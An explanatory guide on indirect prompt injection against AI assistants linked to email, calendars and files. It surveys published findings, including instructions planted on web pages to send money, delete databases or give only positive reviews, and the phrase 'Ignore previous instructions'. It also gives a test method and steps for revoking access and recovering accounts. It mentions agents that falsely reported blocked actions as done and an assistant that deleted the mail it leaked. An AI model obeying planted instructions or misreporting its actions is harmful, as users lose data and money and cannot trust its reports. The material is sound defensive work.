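In March 2026, Unit 42 published 12 cases of prompt injection from the web data that Palo Alto Networks collects. It identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected instructions. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another had instructions to delete a database, and a spa's website had instructions to give only positive reviews. A page advertising fake military glasses contained 24 injection attempts aimed at software that reviews advertisements.

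Many attempts were less serious. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the assistant produce irrelevant output; one author asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Data destruction made up 14.2% and unauthorised transactions 6.2%. Unit 42's text gives 9.5% for getting past content moderation, but its chart gives 5.5%. The shares total only 95.5% with the chart's figure, so 9.5% is probably correct.

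Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections or the number of pages it searched, so these shares don't show how likely an agent is to encounter such a page. It concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, but it rated severity by the action requested in each instruction rather than by the outcome. It knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the glasses page had bypassed a working advertisement checker.

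In April, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first searched for common attack phrases, then had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

The genuine instructions included pranks, requests for assistants to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of the instructions were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete files, but most of these looked like individual authors' experiments or pranks. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks like those researchers published in 2025.

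Google reports that malicious instructions on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, adds ten verified examples from public sites, including attempted fraud and API key theft. Forcepoint also searched for familiar phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". This kind of search can miss an ordinary-looking request, such as the one from "Dan" that led Varonis' agent to give away passwords.

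These surveys provide even less information about connected accounts. Google's archive contains little social media and no private mailboxes, calendars or shared drives, and an attacker targeting a particular person doesn't need to put the instructions on a public page. The surveys suggest that someone browsing ordinary websites will mostly encounter crude attempts, but an employer can't use them to estimate how many hostile emails its staff receive.

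### Testing one's own set-up

Developers measure published attack rates in their own test environments, where the instructions, permissions and data differ from those in a user's set-up. VentureBeat therefore advises organisations to run their own injection tests and set a pass mark before any agent goes live. A small test can also reveal settings that don't work as expected. Testers need their employer's permission to test a work system, and should use only accounts and web pages they control.

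1. **Create two dummy accounts.** One is connected to the assistant, and the other plays the stranger. Neither should have real contacts, payment details or links to a real account. The assistant should have the same model, permissions and settings it would have in real use. A browser agent also needs a profile that is signed in to nothing else.
2. **Add marked fake data.** The mail, files and calendar should look ordinary, partly so that the model has less reason to suspect a test. Each store gets its own invented phrase, such as the name of a project that doesn't exist. If the phrase later appears somewhere unexpected, the tester knows which store it came from.
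3. **Put a harmless instruction in each source.** Each one should ask for something easy to recognise and undo, and each should produce a different result, so that the tester can tell which instruction the assistant followed.
4. **Prepare benign controls.** These are the same items without the instruction. They show whether the assistant does the same thing anyway, and whether it can still complete the task.
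5. **Make ordinary requests.** The tester asks for something the real user would want, such as a summary of the day's mail, and never mentions the instruction. Each version should run at least 20 times, in new chats, with any saved memories deleted between runs.

The table gives one possible test for each of four sources.

| Source | Harmless instruction | Control | Sign that the assistant followed it |
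|---|---|---|---|
| Email | End the summary with a chosen word | The same email without the instruction | The word appears at the end |
| Calendar invitation | Add a private event with an invented title | An invitation with an ordinary title | The new event appears |
| Shared document | Write a draft to the second dummy account | The same document without the instruction | The draft appears |
| Web page | Open another page on the tester's site | The same page with only an ordinary link | The site's log records a visit |

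The control runs matter most for the web page, because an agent may open a link for a good reason. If it opens the second page in 8 of 20 runs with the instruction and 7 of 20 without it, the instruction probably made little difference.

#### What to record

For each run, the tester should record the date, the product and model, the settings, the permissions, the source of the instruction, and the exact wording of both the instruction and the user's request. Instead of just "passed" or "failed", the result should say whether the assistant ignored the instruction, warned the user about it, tried to follow it and was blocked, or carried it out. A blocked attempt means the model tried to follow the stranger's instruction and a separate limit prevented the action, so removing that limit later would expose the user.

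The tester should also record whether an approval request appeared and whether it described the action correctly. The activity logs and the contents of the account are better evidence than the assistant's own report, since some of Hossen's agents wrongly reported that a blocked request had gone through.

#### Reading the results

If the assistant follows a test instruction, such as adding a word to a summary, a stranger's text can steer it in that set-up. It might still refuse to forward private mail, because a model may treat the added word as harmless and a data leak as harmful. But there is little reason to wait for a more alarming result before removing any means of sending data out that the task doesn't need.

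A test with no failures is much weaker evidence. An assistant that obeyed 14% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing 20 independent runs. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the tester would need about 600 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the wording tested, and developers are most likely to have trained the model to resist simple instructions. A real attacker can keep revising the wording. The company may also change the model or its safeguards at any time, so the test needs repeating after an update, a new connector or a change of settings.

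Tests of firm limits can be more conclusive. If a connector is supposed to be read-only, the tester can ask the assistant directly to send a message to the second dummy account. A refusal from the model doesn't show that the connector lacks permission to send, because the model might agree next time. The tester should check the scopes listed in the account's security settings and, if possible, get the assistant to make the request to see whether the service itself rejects it.

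## Watching connected accounts, revoking access and recovering

A user who finds an email in their sent folder that they didn't write has to work out who or what sent it, then revoke the access that allowed it. Both tasks involve the assistant's company, the account provider and the browser, because each keeps some of the records and controls some of the access.

### What the records show

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
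|---|---|---|
| The assistant's chats and tasks | The user's requests, the replies and often the sources | Actions the assistant didn't report; deleted chats |
| The account provider's list of connected apps | Which apps have access, and to what | What each app did; agents that use the browser |
| The organisation's audit logs | New connections and, in some products, each request | Events before logging began; employees' personal accounts |
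| The browser | Pages visited and the extension's permissions | Whether the user or an agent clicked; work done in the cloud |

An agent in a signed-in browser leaves nearly the same traces as the user. If it sends an email at 14:02, the mail service records a message from the user's usual browser and internet address. Malwarebytes warns that a rogue extension could make Claude send email this way with no obvious sign that the request came from anyone other than the user. The browser history may show the mail site at 14:02, but the user could have had it open anyway.

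A record of the agent's own steps is more useful. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* explains where users can find the sites they have approved and the extension's permission history. Companies on the Enterprise plan can get transcripts of Claude in Chrome sessions, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, and could use them to check whether Claude was working in the mailbox at 14:02. Anthropic captures the transcripts only while employees are signed in with their Enterprise account.

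A connector leaves even less evidence on the user's device, because its requests come from the assistant's servers, as the transfer in ShadowLeak did. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its app traffic comes from, so an administrator can look for them in the account provider's logs. A match shows that the request came through ChatGPT, but not whether the user or a hostile email prompted it.

Organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can also export app logs. Each entry gives the time, the user, the app and either the request or the response. OpenAI keeps these files for only 30 days, so a company that discovers a leak after six weeks will have no app log of it unless it saved a copy. OpenAI also can't recreate entries from before logging began. The logs would include an agent's search of a mailbox, but might not include a web request it then made with a different tool.

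Anthropic's logs have gaps too. Its downloadable audit file covers only a limited period and contains no chats. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta of session transcripts for those two products, but it excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On Anthropic's developer platform, logging starts only once a company enables it, and it excludes users' exchanges with the model (Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*).

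### Warning signs

An attacker who had access for a few minutes may have made changes that remain in effect after that access ends. The user should check for them directly in each account's settings, because an assistant under an attacker's influence may give a false report.

| Sign | Where to look | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A new forwarding address or mail filter | The mailbox's forwarding and filter settings | The user set it up long ago |
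| An unknown connected app | The account provider's list of apps | A familiar product that uses its parent company's name |
| A new webhook | The integration or developer settings of each connected service | A colleague added it for a known tool |
| A file shared with a stranger | The file's sharing settings and activity history | A colleague with editing rights shared it |
| A memory the user didn't create | The assistant's memory settings | The assistant saved it from an ordinary chat |
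| An unknown session | The assistant's list of active sessions | A VPN, or an inaccurate location |
| An unknown scheduled task | The assistant's list of tasks | The user accepted a suggestion and forgot it |

A Sent folder with no suspicious messages doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have deleted what it sent, as Claude did in the ClaudeBleed test. The recipient's replies or the mail provider's delivery log may still reveal the message.

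The list of sessions gives each session's device, approximate location and time of last update. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* notes that a policy change can also alter that time, so a recent time doesn't prove that anyone used the session.

### What each kind of revocation does

| Step | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the assistant's extension | The agent's access through that browser profile | Connectors, other profiles and possibly the extension's login token |
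| Disconnecting the account in the assistant | Future requests through that connection | Chats, saved files, memories and other connections |
| Removing the app's access at the account provider | The app's access to that account | Data the app has already copied; the browser's signed-in sessions |
| Signing out of all the assistant's sessions | Access from browsers, phones and desktop apps | Connectors and some tokens for coding tools |
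| Changing the Google password | Tokens that include access to mail | Calendar-only tokens, app passwords, shared files and forwarding rules |

An extension's login token may still work after the extension is removed. Aident AI's *Claude for Chrome Still Logged In After Logout* relays reports from users whose Claude extension stayed signed in after they had logged out of every device. Aident AI sells a product for connecting agents to services, and its article doesn't include confirmation from Anthropic. But users can easily run the suggested check, which is to sign out everywhere, open the extension's panel without typing anything, and see whether it asks for a new login. If it doesn't, the user should disable the extension in every browser profile and ask Anthropic to cancel its tokens.

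**Disconnecting inside the assistant** stops future access, but according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, existing chats, saved files and memories remain. Deleting a chat or a memory doesn't disconnect the account. If an administrator has set up a synced index, it can continue for other employees after one person disconnects. ChatGPT may also have several accounts connected to the same app, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting one can leave the others active.

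Claude keeps retrieved data with the chat that used it, so the user has to delete that chat to remove the data (Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*). Users need to check separately for data in products that keep an index. Mistral's assistant stores no lasting copy of connected email, but it indexes files from Google Drive and keeps that index after a user disconnects, according to Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a connector*.

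Disconnecting an account from an assistant may not cancel the token at the service that issued it. OpenAI says it typically revokes and deletes credentials when a user or administrator switches an app off. Anthropic's guide describes disconnecting in Claude and deleting the connection at Google as separate steps, and doesn't say whether the first cancels the token. A user who does both doesn't have to rely on the assistant's company to cancel it.

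**Removing access at Google** means removing the link labeled "Access to your Google Account" on Google's linked apps page. The page also lists "Sign in with Google" links, which only let the user log in to the app, and "Linked account" links, which give Google access to the user's account at the other company. Removing only the sign-in link could leave the assistant's access to Gmail in place. An earlier version of Google's help page warned that an app may keep data it has already received. Google's new contract for agents requires deletion, but the user can't check that it has happened.

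**Signing out of all sessions** can take up to 30 minutes in ChatGPT, and the list of active sessions doesn't show or manage connected apps or Codex command-line sessions (OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*). Anthropic's equivalent button signs out browsers, phones and desktop apps immediately, but users have to delete Claude Code's tokens on a separate settings page (Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions*).

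**Changing the password** does more at Google than many users expect. It cancels both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of apps with permission to use mail, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. There are exceptions:

- Programs built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating an account, keep their access even if they read mail.
- App passwords, which some older mail programs use instead of OAuth, still work.
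- A mail program that is already connected through IMAP, an older standard for reading mail, can continue until its access token expires, usually within an hour.
- If the user changes the password on an Android device, that device stays connected.

The rule also doesn't cover every Google service. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* reports that a token with access only to the calendar survives a password change, and a token for Drive alone probably does too. A password change cancels tokens for mail, and Google can also cancel a refresh token that nobody has used for six months, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). A thief who uses a Drive token regularly would avoid both kinds of cancellation. In *The modern attack chain* (2026), a sponsored article on Help Net Security, Rajan Kapoor of Material Security writes that stolen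 OAuth tokens survive password resets and don't expire, which is too broad for Google accounts.

In Microsoft 365, an administrator can remove an app's permissions and revoke a user's sessions in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing sign-ins. An access token that Entra has already issued may still work for an hour or more, so the administrator should keep watching the logs after revoking access.

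### Recovering a personal account

Suppose a user finds a message in their Sent folder that they didn't write, with a customer list attached. They have connected Gmail to ChatGPT and use Claude's extension. They don't yet know whether ChatGPT, Claude or a thief sent the message, so they have to treat all three as possible.

1. **Stop the agents.** The user disables Claude's extension in every browser profile and stops any task that is running. Closing the chat window may not be enough. OpenAI lets some users create tasks that start whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, and a hostile email that meets the task's conditions could start one. The user should pause these tasks, and then disconnect Gmail to stop ChatGPT from monitoring the mailbox.
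2. **Save the records.** The user takes screenshots of the sent message, recent chats, memories, connected apps, active sessions and the extension's permission history, with the times visible. They shouldn't delete any chats yet, because the chats may show what the assistant read. They also shouldn't copy cookies or tokens into their notes or send them to a support team.
3. **Revoke grants and sessions.** The user removes ChatGPT's and Claude's access on Google's linked apps page, along with any app they don't recognise. They then sign out of every session with both assistants and delete any tokens for coding tools.
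4. **Secure the mailbox before any other account.** Using a device that they have no reason to think is infected, the user changes the Google password, signs out unknown devices, and checks the recovery address and phone number. Claude accepts a Google login or a link sent by email, so an intruder who still had the mailbox could get straight back into Claude. If there are signs of such an intruder, the user should sign out of Claude again after this step.
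5. **Remove lasting changes.** The user deletes unfamiliar forwarding addresses, filters, app passwords and webhooks, and withdraws access to any files shared with strangers.
6. **Clear memories and copied data.** With the records saved elsewhere, the user deletes any chats containing private mail and any suspicious memories, which can outlast the attacker's file or email, as in ZombieAgent. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, though it may keep some for longer for security or legal reasons.
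7. **Replace exposed secrets.** The user changes any password or key that was in the message or in the chats. If the records don't show what the agent read, the user should also replace the secrets elsewhere in the mailbox, starting with those for banking and work.
8. **Tell the people affected.** The user tells the customers what information the list contained and when it went out, and asks the recipient to delete it. They should also report the incident to the assistant's company, and to their employer if the list belongs to it.

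The user can then decide whether to reconnect Gmail. Waiting until they know which route the message took makes sense, because reconnecting could allow the same attack again. If they do reconnect, ChatGPT requires them to approve every permission it requests for the Google apps they select, so they can grant less access only by selecting fewer apps.

### Recovering an organisation's accounts

An administrator has to assume that the same app or hostile email has reached other employees. If the affected account belongs to a company, the administrator should take these steps while the employee stops the agent and saves what is on their screen:

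1. **Block the app for everyone who might be affected.** In ChatGPT, limiting an app's live actions doesn't necessarily stop answers that draw on a synced index. Disabling a sync app deactivates the index, but OpenAI then schedules it for deletion. The administrator should first record which files the index covered and who could search it.
2. **Export the logs.** This includes the logs from the assistant's company, the account provider and the service that handles employees' sign-ins. OpenAI's 30-day limit makes its app logs the most urgent. Entries normally appear within half an hour, so a second export later in the day will catch the last actions before the block.
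3. **Find every grant.** The administrator searches for the app's client ID across the organisation and revokes all of its grants, including any that employees made without approval, as happened at Vercel. OpenAI can also stop employees from connecting work accounts to personal ChatGPT workspaces, but OpenAI notes that this restriction doesn't disconnect existing connections.
4. **End the employee's sessions.** ChatGPT's own list of sessions isn't available for accounts linked to an organisation's single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services. Blocking the employee's login there prevents new sessions but may not end those already open, so the administrator should confirm with OpenAI that they have ended.
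5. **Search other accounts for the same attack.** The hostile message may be in other mailboxes. The administrator should remove it after saving a copy, then look for the same forwarding address, webhook or outside recipient across the organisation.
6. **Replace shared secrets and notify people.** Someone has to own each exposed key and confirm that the old one no longer works. The company's lawyers should be involved early. Under EU data protection law, for example, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

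### Reviewing unused grants

Google tokens expire after six months without use, which gives an attacker plenty of time to steal one. A token also won't expire this way if a forgotten assistant is still using it in the background. The intervals below are suggestions, and an account with access to especially sensitive data needs more frequent checks.

| When | Individual | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
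| After a one-off task | Disconnect the account in the assistant and remove the grant at the provider | End any temporary approval |
| Every month | Check forwarding rules, memories, tasks and sessions if an assistant can read or change the mailbox | Confirm that log exports are complete and reach back past OpenAI's 30 days |
| Every three months | Remove every app not used since the last review | List grants by scope and ask each app's owner whether the company still needs it |
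| When a product closes, changes owner or reports a break-in | Revoke its access the same day | Search for its client ID and revoke all of its grants |
| When an employee changes jobs or leaves | Disconnect work accounts from personal assistants | Revoke the employee's grants and transfer or delete their scheduled tasks |

Google's linked apps page can filter apps by product, so a user with little time can start with those that have access to Gmail. An administrator also has to review what each remaining app can do. If someone enables all of an app's read and write actions in ChatGPT, a setting also turns on any actions the app gains later. An app that the company approved for searching and drafting could therefore gain file sharing without another review, unless the administrator changes that setting.
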